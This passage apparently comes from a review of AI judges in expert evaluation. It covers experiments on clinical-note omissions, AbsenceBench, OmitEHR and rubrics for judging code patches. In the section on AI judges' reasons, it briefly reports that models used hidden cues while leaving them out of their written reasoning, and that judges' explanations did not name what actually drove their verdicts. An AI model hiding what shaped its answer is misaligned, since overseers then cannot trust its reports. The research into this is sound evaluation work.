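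AI judges also don't always resemble lay raters when they simply score quality. *SummEval*, a set of article summaries, has separate ratings from experts and crowdworkers. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', and making the judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 on every criterion except fluency.

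The difference may arise because someone judging a summary can check it against the article, while a dietitian comparing two answers has to know things that neither contains. A result from cybersecurity fits this explanation. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 agreed with experts' preferences in 80% of cases, and in more than 90% when it also received carefully chosen background documents.

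Newer AI judges still differ from experts in some areas. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges without a rubric generally agreed with clinical specialists about which AI tool was best but ranked the others differently. The average correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. The differences between tools were also larger in the judges' evaluations than in the specialists'.

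By contrast, in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 matched individual experts' choices between AI-written research reports 68% of the time, while the experts matched one another 58% of the time. That test used ten pairs of reports, so the judge's true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. These two studies compared only the verdicts, so they can't show whether the judges now detect what the dietitians and psychologists noticed.

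### Turning reasons into criteria

An expert's reason for preferring one answer depends partly on what the two answers contain. Asking for criteria in advance shows what the expert would look for in any answer. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians and five mathematics teachers to write criteria for three tasks in their field. People who had used a dietitian or tutor did the same, as did GPT-4o. All of them wrote criteria after reading the task, then revised them after seeing three answers.

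In one task, a person who wanted to manage their blood sugar asked about a breakfast cereal. A dietitian wrote that the answer should recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugars and at least 10% for both fibre and protein. A lay user wanted the answer to include high-fibre foods. GPT-4o wrote that the explanation should include "potential cereal substitutions", which mostly repeats the request. For a question about losing weight, three of the five dietitians wanted the model to ask follow-up questions, such as how much weight the person hoped to lose and by when.

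The experts wrote more specific criteria, and in nutrition, though not in mathematics, they wrote somewhat more of them. Lay users paid more attention to layout and wanted diagrams, which the teachers never requested. Only GPT-4o's criteria included whether an explanation suited the student's grade level, so a rubric based on the teachers' criteria alone would have left this out. The teachers may have thought it too obvious to write down or forgotten it.

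Participants sometimes added criteria after seeing the answers. One dietitian noticed that the cereal's allergens were missing and added a criterion that an answer should list them. Experts and lay users could say what they liked or disliked in an answer, but sometimes found it hard to write a criterion that captured it. This may be because part of their judgment is tacit. It could also be because they lacked practice, since none of the experts had written criteria for a language model before.

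The chatbot team that Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues followed had the same difficulty on a real project. The developers first hoped to record consultations between teaching experts and lecturers, but recording threatened the trust those conversations depend on. They then staged four conversations, which produced too little material. The team therefore collected about 130 typed dialogues with a simulated instructor and used them to generate 1,000 synthetic ones. Nobody checked the synthetic dialogues directly before the team trained the chatbot on them. Each step made the data easier to collect but less like an actual consultation.

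Experts also helped write the criteria for the team's AI judge, in three workshops with two experts each. Several kept evaluating the chatbot instead of the criteria. They noticed where the judge's scores differed from their own and tried to fix the wording of the criteria, but they could not rerun the judge to see whether a change had worked. As a result, they made only minor edits.

The experts found rating whole conversations too tedious, so the developers took over. They believed the workshops had taught them how the experts would apply the criteria. They also questioned the value of any criterion on which most scores were perfect, because it did not help them tell two models apart. That makes sense if the outputs are good, but in *CounselBench* the judges gave perfect toxicity scores to answers that worried professionals. A team following this practice could drop a criterion because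 its judge was unable to apply it.

Some experts had mixed feelings about handing over their knowledge. One described giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" even though it might take over the job. Others thought much of their work could not be handed over, because lecturers need someone they can trust with problems that could damage their careers.

### How far reasons can reveal tacit judgment

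Psychologists have long doubted that people can reliably report why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would.

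An expert's idea of a plausible cause comes from professional training. A dietitian might prefer an answer because it is well laid out and then sincerely explain that it follows dietary guidelines. Her explanation would reveal a norm of her profession but not why she chose the answer. The stockings are an extreme case, though, because there was no good reason to prefer any of them, whereas an expert who spots a false statement has a good reason for her preference.

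Clinicians' reports about their own decisions can also be incomplete. In *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, people chose which patient should receive a treatment and then endorsed a general policy that conflicted with their choice. The researchers think people probably construct their preferences from the options in front of them. If so, the criteria an expert writes in advance may differ from the ones they later use.

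In *Person- and job-specific factors of intuitive decision-making in clinical practice*, a survey of Hungarian physicians and nurses, 40% said they relied on intuition in their decisions. The researchers treat this figure as a minimum because respondents had to notice that they used intuition and be willing to admit it.

Labels may never capture some of an expert's tacit knowledge. *Basing intubation of acutely hypoxemic patients on physiologic principles* argues that physicians may be unable to say exactly why they decide to put a breathing tube into a patient. It also says that an experienced physician assesses a patient very differently at the bedside than after hearing a junior colleague describe the patient over the telephone. An expert annotator reading a chatbot's answer is more like the physician on the telephone, so whatever they would have sensed at the bedside is missing before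 an AI judge is involved.

Experts' stated reasons can also omit influences that are not knowledge. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which professional judges were more likely to rule for a sympathetic defendant, although sympathy had no legal relevance. Students followed precedent more closely, and GPT-4o behaved more like the students. Few judges would cite sympathy as grounds for a ruling. An AI judge that does not reproduce this influence loses part of what drives experts' decisions, but many people would consider that an improvement.

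An AI judge's reasons are at least as hard to trust. In the study of dietitians and psychologists, the software recorded GPT-4's choice before prompting it for an explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced the choice. Even if a judge gave its reasons first, it could still leave out factors that affected its choice. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites experiments in which models used hidden cues to reach an answer but omitted them from their written reasoning.

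*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) describes a test of AI judges that resembles the stockings experiment. The researchers changed how recordings of speech sounded and asked the judges to rate them. The judges' explanations often used generic language from the rubric and failed to name the feature the researchers had changed. Most studies would not catch this. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that the research it reviewed had checked whether judges' explanations were coherent or consistent, but not whether they reflected what had produced the verdict.

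AI judges cannot yet check reasons dependably. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models assessed whether passages from human-rights cases were enough to explain the outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was fair at best, and the sample of 30 documents was too small for even that result to be statistically reliable. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites a benchmark on which judges performed near chance at recognising incomplete justifications of rule-based decisions.

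Still, a reason can contain knowledge even if it did not cause the choice. When a dietitian writes that an answer misstates the risk from carbohydrates, anyone can check the claim, and a developer can add it to a rubric. An omission is weaker evidence that knowledge is missing. If GPT-4's explanation doesn't mention the error, the model may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have that knowledge and have written about something else. Asking it directly whether the answer's statement about the risk is true would help distinguish these cases.

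Finding out what drives a choice takes evidence other than the reasons people give. TRACE estimates what influences people from many of their choices. Researchers can also delete a single item from an answer and see whether the verdict changes.

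## Experiments with deliberately removed information

Deleting a single fact from a text tests a judge more directly than comparing explanations, because the researcher knows exactly what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, ran such a test on clinical notes. Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in such notes. The usual automatic check is an AI judge that reads the consultation transcript and the note, then reports any problems.

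The researchers work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and they designed one of the methods they recommend. They have released their notes, prompts and judgments, so others can check the results.

### Building a note with one known gap

Fox and colleagues built their own correct versions of consultation notes instead of using the clinician-written notes that come with public collections of practice consultations. They did this because all 98 of the clinicians' notes they compared with the transcripts had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

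1. A language model lists the facts that the transcript establishes, without seeing any note. Three further model calls check the list against the transcript.
2. A model repairs the clinician's note until it agrees with the list. The result is the clean note.
3. A model removes one fact from a copy of the clean note. In other copies, it adds a false statement or alters a true one.
4. Models from different families check that the removed fact is really gone and that the note still reads naturally.

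The first step seems reliable. For 27 consultations, human authors had already written down the facts, and the model recovered 646 of the 650.

Removing a fact was harder than expected because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the clinical notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the final check, so the researchers also built notes in which part or all of the fact remains. The main test set has 293 omissions from 112 consultations. In 150 of them the fact is completely gone, in 86 a fragment remains, and in 57 the note still states the fact somewhere else. Another 202 notes contain a commission.

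### Two ways to score the judge

*Paired discrimination* measures whether the judge scores the damaged note below the clean one. A tie counts as half:

paired discrimination = share of pairs in the right order + ½ × share of ties

One judge gave the note with the omission a lower score in 27% of pairs, the same score in 63%, and a higher score in 10%. Counting each tie as half, its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585, where a coin flip would give 0.5.

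This measure overstates how well the judge would do in practice, because nobody who uses a scribe has a perfect copy of the note to compare with. *Single-note detection*, in which the judge sees one note and either flags it or doesn't, is closer to real use. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean notes that the judge flags, because a judge that flagged every note would detect every omission. Fox and colleagues call detection usable if the detection rate clearly exceeds the false-alarm rate and the false-alarm rate is no more than 10%.

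### Results across eight designs

The researchers built eight judges from one model in the GPT family by varying three choices. Each judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note (faithfulness), or also whether the note left out anything important (completeness). It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked it once or combined eight answers. The last two columns show how often each judge flagged notes with an omission and how often it flagged clean notes.

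| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
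| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for commissions and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The first four judges were not told to look for omissions, so their low scores are unsurprising. The last four were told to, which makes them a fairer test, but they did only slightly better. Two of these four flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about a third of the perfect notes.

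The best of the eight did somewhat better when the missing fact was critical (0.683) than when it was peripheral (0.568). It was close to chance when the note restated the fact elsewhere (0.526).

When Fox and colleagues counted only the newly built omissions, the gap for the best judge widened slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329. This comparison addresses the possible objection that the commissions were easier, since all of them came from an earlier round of construction while most of the omissions were new.

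They also tested the best judge on MEDEC, a set of clinical texts in which physicians labelled the errors. Each text is either correct or has one wrong statement, and comes with its correction. On 300 of these texts, the judge reached a paired discrimination of 0.827 and caught 51% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%. So it can find errors of commission that the researchers did not plant. However, MEDEC contains no omissions, and the omission half of the experiment has no comparable outside check. The researchers say the main open question is whether clinicians would regard each removed fact as a failure of documentation.

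The gap also appeared with a judge from another model family, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it scored faithfulness and completeness once, it reached 0.961 on commissions and 0.683 on omissions. But it flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and 2.1% of the clean notes, which counts as usable detection. The failure on single notes therefore depends partly on the model. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini always reasons a little before it answers, while the GPT judges answered without reasoning.

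### Why a missing fact is hard to see

Fox and colleagues think omissions are hard to detect because they leave no text to inspect. A judge can compare a wrong dose in a note with the transcript, but when the note leaves out an allergy, nothing in the note prompts the judge to check for one.

They take this idea from *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software projects. A simple program could solve the task perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%, and no model exceeded 40% on the software changes. When the researchers inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86%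 on software changes.

AbsenceBench took its inserted lines from Harry Potter. They must have stood out in a poem or a piece of code, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap between detecting insertions and detecting omissions. Fox's commissions were meant to be plausible, which makes the gap in clinical notes more convincing. The models in AbsenceBench are also old by now.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism current language models use to relate one part of a text to another. The model computes a query for each piece of text and compares it with the keys of the other pieces. A deleted line has no key in the copy, so no query can match it. To test this explanation, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%, and its score on software changes rose from 36% to 65%.

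This result fits the explanation but does not prove it. The marker also indicates where to look and how many lines to find, which would help a human reader too. The deleted line still has a key in the original document, so a model could find the gap by searching the copy for each original line. Perhaps the models can do this but do not do it reliably unless something prompts them.

A third experiment, which used no long documents, points to the same difficulty. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review answer keys, which are lists of every acceptable answer to a question. Some keys had a wrong item added, and others had a correct item removed. The models caught the added items six to seven times as often as they noticed the missing ones. After subtracting false alarms on undamaged keys, detection was 0.30 for additions and 0.09 for omissions, which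 was not clearly above zero. Chen and colleagues argue that a reviewer can check each item on the list but has to think of a missing item unaided, which is most of the work of writing the list.

### Rewording, voting and automatic prompt improvement

If the explanation is right, asking the same question differently should not help much. The table above covers three ways to do this. On average, telling the judge to check completeness raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.052, asking for a score raised it by 0.053, and combining eight answers raised it by 0.036. None made detection on single notes usable.

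The prompt for Composo's own commercial judge included a line saying that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line didn't help. Replacing it with an instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 16% to 26%. The judge still missed about three quarters of the omissions, and its false alarm rate stayed at 12%, above the 10% limit.

The researchers also used GEPA, a method in which a language model reads a judge's mistakes, rewrites the judge's prompt and keeps the new version if it scores better. They ran the search on one group of consultations and tested the winning prompts on 47 others. A prompt for checking individual facts gained 5.2 points during the search but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on the new consultations. A prompt for the best of the eight judges gained 0.4 points, far less than the variation between repeated runs.

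The judges in these searches had to answer briefly and without reasoning, so the searches don't rule out that some prompt could work. In an early search, the winning prompt told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check them one by one, but the judge had no room to do this.

### Listing the facts first

Both methods that did work also list the facts and then check each one. This replaces an open question ("is anything missing?") with many narrow ones ("does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?"). Fox and colleagues built one version as a series of steps.

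1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. There are about 39.
2. Another call removes facts that are unsupported or duplicated and grades the rest by severity, which leaves about 38.
3. The judge decides for each fact whether the note records it.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The last step, a rule about critical facts, catches more omissions than averaging the verdicts into a coverage score. On notes set aside for testing, the rule caught 20.6% of omissions, while the best cut-off on the average caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. One missing fact out of 38 changes the average by less than three percentage points. Clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929.

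The second method uses the prompt from the early GEPA search, but now allows the model to reason. The model makes the list and checks it within one call, then gives a score. The system flags a note if it scores below 10 in at least two of three runs.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
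| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the user receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

Suppose 30 of 100 notes lack an important fact. At these rates, the single prompt would catch about 11 of the 30, miss the other 19, and wrongly flag about four of the 70 complete notes. The separate steps would catch about seven and wrongly flag two.

Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the finished list of facts but still asked for one overall score, to test how much the list alone helps. The judge's paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. With a separate verdict on each fact, paired discrimination was 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about a third of the gain, and the separate verdicts for the rest. Even with the list, the ordinary judge used only four different scores for 198 notes.

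This result may be circular, because the benchmark defines an omission as an item missing from a list of facts, and the successful method also makes such a list and looks for missing items. The researchers reply that a cruder method, using different prompts and a list from a different model, separated the notes about as well (0.801). They also showed a physician ten notes on which the separate steps and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without saying which judgment came from which method. The physician agreed with the judgment from the separate steps on all ten.

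These replies help only partly. The cruder method also lists facts from the transcript, so its success doesn't show that clinicians would define an omission the same way, and the physician was the study's lead author.

Listing facts also makes false additions harder to detect. A false statement added to a note doesn't remove any of the listed facts, so it barely changes the coverage score. The separate steps scored 0.661 on commissions, lower than any of the eight ordinary judges. A developer who used them would need a second judge for faithfulness.

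### More time to reason

The separate steps also use far more computation than a single short answer, which might be the real reason they work. Fox and colleagues therefore gave several judges a reasoning budget, which let them work through the problem before answering, and left the prompts unchanged. The figures are for paired discrimination on 131 omissions.

| Judge | No reasoning | High reasoning |
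|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge of faithfulness and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same judge with the list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Hand-written prompt with eight worked examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Prompt from the early GEPA search | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 | not tested |

Reasoning closed about half the gap between the ordinary judge and the separate verdicts. Commission scores rose too, and the difference between omissions and commissions grew, although this part of the test used only 20 commissions.

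The table also suggests that the instruction to list facts may matter less to the single prompt's success than it appears to. Once the ordinary judge can reason, it separates damaged notes from clean ones just as well (0.670 against 0.669) without being told to list facts. The advantage of the GEPA prompt is that it gives nearly all clean notes exactly 10, which makes a simple rule possible. Nobody tested whether the ordinary judge would also score clean notes this way with a reasoning budget.

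### Facts that survive in another part of the note

Neither method reliably detects an omission when the note drops a fact from its proper section but restates it elsewhere. For example, a finding may be missing from the examination section while the doctor's assessment still relies on it. The separate steps caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind. The single prompt caught four, or 7%, about the same as its false-alarm rate. With more reasoning, paired discrimination stayed at chance, between 0.495 and 0.546.

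In 55 of the 61 notes that still contain the fact after the deletion, Fox and colleagues found the surviving statement under a different heading, so a reader has to go through the whole note to find it. This is their reply to the objection that the judge is right not to flag an omission in these notes. How much the location matters depends on how clinicians use notes. In 37 of the 61, the fact survives in the assessment and plan, where many readers would probably see it. Where a fact belongs in a note is a domain norm, and a method that only checks whether the note contains the fact does not test that norm. The researchers suggest checking coverage section by section but have not tried it.

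### Notes from real scribes

Fox and colleagues ran their judges on 261 real notes from three commercial scribes. These notes are messier than notes with one planted omission. In an earlier audit, a panel of AI models had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no error in the other 174.

| Judge | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Notes with no known error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
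| Separate steps | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection and apparent false alarms both rose. Some of those alarms are probably correct, because the audit may have missed omissions. The separate steps found about two critical or lesser facts missing per real note, compared with one per constructed note. Still, a developer could not reuse the benchmark's cut-offs and expect the same error rates. After the researchers chose a stricter cut-off, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and flagged 5.2% of the others.

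When the separate steps flagged a note with a confirmed omission, they named the same missing fact as the panel in about three quarters of cases. This figure comes from a rough comparison of wording, but it suggests that many of the correct flags were made for the right reason.

### Do people miss omissions too?

Fox and colleagues did not test any human reviewers. For comparison, they cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, but they caught about the same share of the other errors.

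The physicians' detection rate is similar to that of the two best AI methods, though the tasks are too different for a ranking. An ordinary AI judge that is good at finding false statements may be poor at finding missing information, so testing it only on false statements gives a misleading idea of how well it checks notes. For the physicians in Biro's study, by contrast, performance on one kind of error was a fair guide to performance on the other.

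Other evidence is less clear. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, concludes from several simulation studies that omissions may be especially hard for people to identify because a reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Detection also varies with the task. Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50% of omissions in a study by Bedi and colleagues (2026), cited by Fox and colleagues. In another study, twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports found between 42% and 92% of them. The claim that experts do not miss omissions selectively therefore rests mainly on one study of one task.

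If a physician overlooks two thirds of the omissions in a message, a label from that physician alone will often rate an incomplete answer as good. An AI judge could match that label perfectly and miss the same omissions. The psychologists and dietitians who pointed out missing essentials in their written reasons may also have missed others.

### Which missing facts matter

A hospital record can run to hundreds of sentences, and a good summary leaves most of them out, so finding a harmful omission requires judging which facts are important. Language models do not seem to agree on this. When two leading models graded the same details for Fox and colleagues without written guidance, their kappa was only 0.18. A pair of graders with a written rubric reached 0.66, but the researchers had also changed one of the models and the set of details.

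Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, tried to learn which information is important from the summaries clinicians write. They compared each of 2.9 million sentences from the records of 5,000 hospital admissions with the summary a clinician had written at the time. They then trained a small model to predict which sentences a clinician's summary would reflect. For a new admission, the system ranks the sentences, and an AI judge checks whether an AI-written summary covers each of the top 100. Any sentence the summary doesn't cover is a candidate omission.

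The researchers compared this with a system that used GPT-5 mini to rate each sentence's importance. Both systems used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check coverage, so they differed only in how they identified what was important. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates from each system for 25 admissions, without knowing which system had produced them.

| Candidates the clinicians confirmed as meaningful omissions | OmitEHR | AI judge of importance |
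|---|---|---|
| At least one clinician | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Both clinicians | 28.4% | 6.8% |
| Average per summary, at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |

This suggests that part of what clinicians know about importance can be learned from their past work, even if nobody has written it down as rules. It fits Polanyi's point that students learn from cases. It also suggests that GPT-5 mini either lacked some of that knowledge or did not apply it when rating the sentences.

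The clinicians saw only what the systems had flagged, so the study does not show how many omissions either system missed. To measure that, they would have had to read about 580 sentences for each admission. The review also included no sentences that the summary already covered, so it did not test how readily the clinicians would confirm a false candidate. Each candidate came with a short explanation by a language model, which may have swayed the clinicians.

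The clinicians also often disagreed with each other. Of the 141 OmitEHR candidates that at least one of them confirmed, both confirmed only 71. When a judge names a different omission from the one a physician has in mind, it may just be disagreeing the way another physician would.

### When no source says what was needed

In all the experiments on clinical notes and summaries, the missing fact is in a transcript or a record, so a careful reader who knew no medicine could find many of the gaps by comparing two documents. But in the ibuprofen example, the patient's question does not mention kidneys, so only someone who knows what a safe answer requires can notice that the kidney warning is missing.

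*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on gaps of this second kind. Three models decided whether chatbot answers to medical questions were complete. The strongest was GPT-5 Mini. The first dataset had 540 answers to questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had recorded what each answer left out and how harmful the omission could be.

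The researchers measured performance with AUC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen incomplete answer a worse score than a randomly chosen complete one. Chance is 0.5, as with paired discrimination, and no judge exceeded 0.56. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges saved them almost no work.

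The best result on the second dataset, 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, was 0.66, but this result is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 judged which of the physicians' criteria each answer met, and an answer counted as complete if it met at least 75% of them, with every criterion weighted equally. By that standard, 77% of the "ideal" answers supplied with HealthBench were incomplete. Some probably lacked only minor points, which a judge could reasonably have ignored.

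A checklist may help an AI judge only as much as the source it was written from. When the judges received the physicians' own criteria for HealthBench, their AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues exclude these figures as circular, since the same criteria had determined the correct labels, but the figures do show that the judges could apply the criteria once they had them. On the first dataset, a language model had to write the checklist itself, and AUC stayed at 0.50 or 0.51. A model-written checklist helped a great deal in Fox's experiment, where the model could take the facts from a transcript.

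The judges' reasons also differed from the clinicians'. When a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed about what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one example about pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning to avoid weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to seek help and a mention of conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. This case would still raise the agreement rate. When only the judge called an answer incomplete, it had usually objected to a gap that wasn't essential.

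Legal work has gaps of this kind too. In Surge AI's tax example, nothing in the client's question pointed to the deadline for her tax break. Chae and colleagues' fire-safety questions test a related skill in models that answer questions, not in judges. To test a judge directly, researchers could delete the deadline from a complete piece of tax advice and see whether a judge without a reference answer scores it lower than the complete version.

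The software changes in AbsenceBench test only the first kind of gap, because the models saw the original. Chen and colleagues come closer to testing the second. They gave models a short description of a program and had them write tests to decide whether a solution was correct, which requires working out what the program must do. The tests accepted only 19% to 42% of correct solutions, often because they enforced requirements that weren't in the description.

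Yet the models were good at choosing what to test. When the researchers replaced the wrong expected results with the output of a program known to be correct, the usable tests caught about 94% of faulty solutions. For short, self-contained problems, the models could apparently identify the cases that mattered but failed to work out the right result for each. A maintainer reviewing a change to a large project also has to know which other parts of the program the change could break, and a short description can't test whether a model can identify them.

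## Giving a judge what experts know

Experts can give a judge the knowledge it lacks by writing it down, usually as a rubric, or by labeling examples that developers use to train the judge. Anyone can read and correct a rubric, but it contains only what the experts managed to state. Training on labels might also carry over judgment they can't put into words, since Polanyi's medical students also learn from cases. Telling a model to act as an expert achieves little, judging by GPT-4's expert personas in dietetics and mental health.

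### Rubrics for Google's patches

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, tried giving a judge expert knowledge in writing at Google. They chose 50 bugs that automatic checking tools had found in the company's code, such as a variable used before it has a value. An AI agent wrote 20 patches for each bug. The researchers kept patches that made the failing test pass and sampled up to three per bug, which left 115 patches for 48 bugs. Someone still has to decide whether these patches are valid, because a patch can pass the test by hiding the symptom without fixing the cause.

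1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the bug report and the known correct fix, then drafts a rubric. A template tells it to state the bug's root cause, list the requirements for a valid fix, and give examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions.
2. An engineer edits the draft and records a reason for each change. A second engineer checks the edits.
3. Gemini reads each patch with the revised rubric and labels it valid or invalid.

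The engineers changed 44 of the 50 draft rubrics. They deleted text from 39, reworded text in 14 and added text to only three. Most edits were small, with a median of 14% of the draft's length. Some rubrics needed edits for several reasons.

| Reason for the edit | Rubrics |
|---|---|
| Removing requirements that a correct fix does not need | 31 |
| Allowing fixes that differ from the known one | 10 |
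| Correcting false statements, for example about the cause of the bug | 9 |
| Clarifying the scope, such as which files a patch may change | 6 |
| Making wording and format consistent | 5 |

The experts therefore helped mainly by recognizing which requirements were unnecessary. Some drafts required new tests or comments unrelated to the bug. Others treated incidental features of the known fix as essential, when an engineer can see that another fix would work just as well. The judges of the Polish medical exams made a similar mistake when they rejected reasonable answers that differed from the reference.

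Three of the researchers then labelled the 115 patches using the revised rubrics and settled disagreements by discussion. They found 44 patches valid and 71 invalid. The table compares their labels with those the judge gave when it received different kinds of help.

| What the judge received | Kappa | Valid patches it accepted | Accepted patches that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The known fix, without a rubric | 0.39 | 84% | 56% |
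| A draft rubric written without the template | 0.29 | 82% | 51% |
| A draft rubric written with the template | 0.38 | 66% | 60% |
| The revised rubric | 0.57 | 93% | 65% |

These rates imply that the judge accepted 29 of the 44 valid patches with the draft rubrics and 41 with the revised ones. It accepted 19 of the 71 invalid patches with the drafts and 22 with the revised rubrics. The engineers' edits led the judge to reject fewer valid patches, but did not make it better at catching invalid ones.

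The drafts may have been incomplete despite the small number of additions, since reviewers can overlook omissions in a rubric too. The engineers may also have needed a requirement they deleted as superfluous, that changes must be minimal. The three raters later disagreed about nine patches because they differed on whether unnecessary changes were acceptable, and the judge made nine of its 25 errors on the same issue. Shi and colleagues now propose a general rule that a patch with unnecessary changes is invalid.

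The gain in kappa from 0.38 to 0.57 is probably inflated, because the raters and the judge used the same revised rubrics. A judge with a different but equally good rubric would have agreed with the raters less. Shi and colleagues' preliminary study shows how large this effect can be.

### Different engineers with the same rubric

In the preliminary study, three of the researchers judged 52 patches for five bugs. Each wrote a rubric for every bug, judged the patches with it, then judged them again with a colleague's rubric.

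| Comparison | Kappa between pairs of verdicts |
|---|---|
| Two raters, each using their own rubric | 0.19 to 0.39 |
| One rater, using two different rubrics | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two raters, using the same rubric | 0.53 to 0.84 |

Kappa across all three raters was only 0.31 when they used their own rubrics. Raters agreed more with a colleague who used the same rubric than with their own scores under a different rubric. Much of the apparent disagreement between experts can therefore come from the different standards they have in mind.

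The three then discussed their disagreements and wrote shared rubrics. Three new raters who used these rubrics on the same patches reached a kappa of 0.66. This figure may be a little high, because the original three had written the rubrics after discussing those patches. In the main study, the engineers revised the rubrics before anyone labelled the patches, and agreement on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.60.

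A shared rubric can raise agreement by passing on knowledge or by settling a matter of taste. Some raters originally disagreed because one of them had misunderstood the code or the cause of the bug, and a rubric that explains the cause corrects this. Others disagreed about whether to tolerate unnecessary changes, and a rubric settles this by making everyone follow one person's choice. Kappa rises in both cases, so the increase doesn't show how much expertise the rubric contains.

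### Rubrics by experts and rubrics by models

Expert rubrics are expensive. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 professionals to write tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each with 15 to 60 criteria. The researchers banned language models at every stage, and each task took 10 to 20 hours. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, this cost is the direct motive for having models write rubrics.

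The criteria experts draft need correction too. ProfBench's reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) collected 19,356 criteria for 1,100 legal and financial tasks from 182 professionals. After a round of review and editing, independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This agreement is good evidence that the listed criteria are sound, but experts who only accept or reject listed criteria cannot report missing ones.

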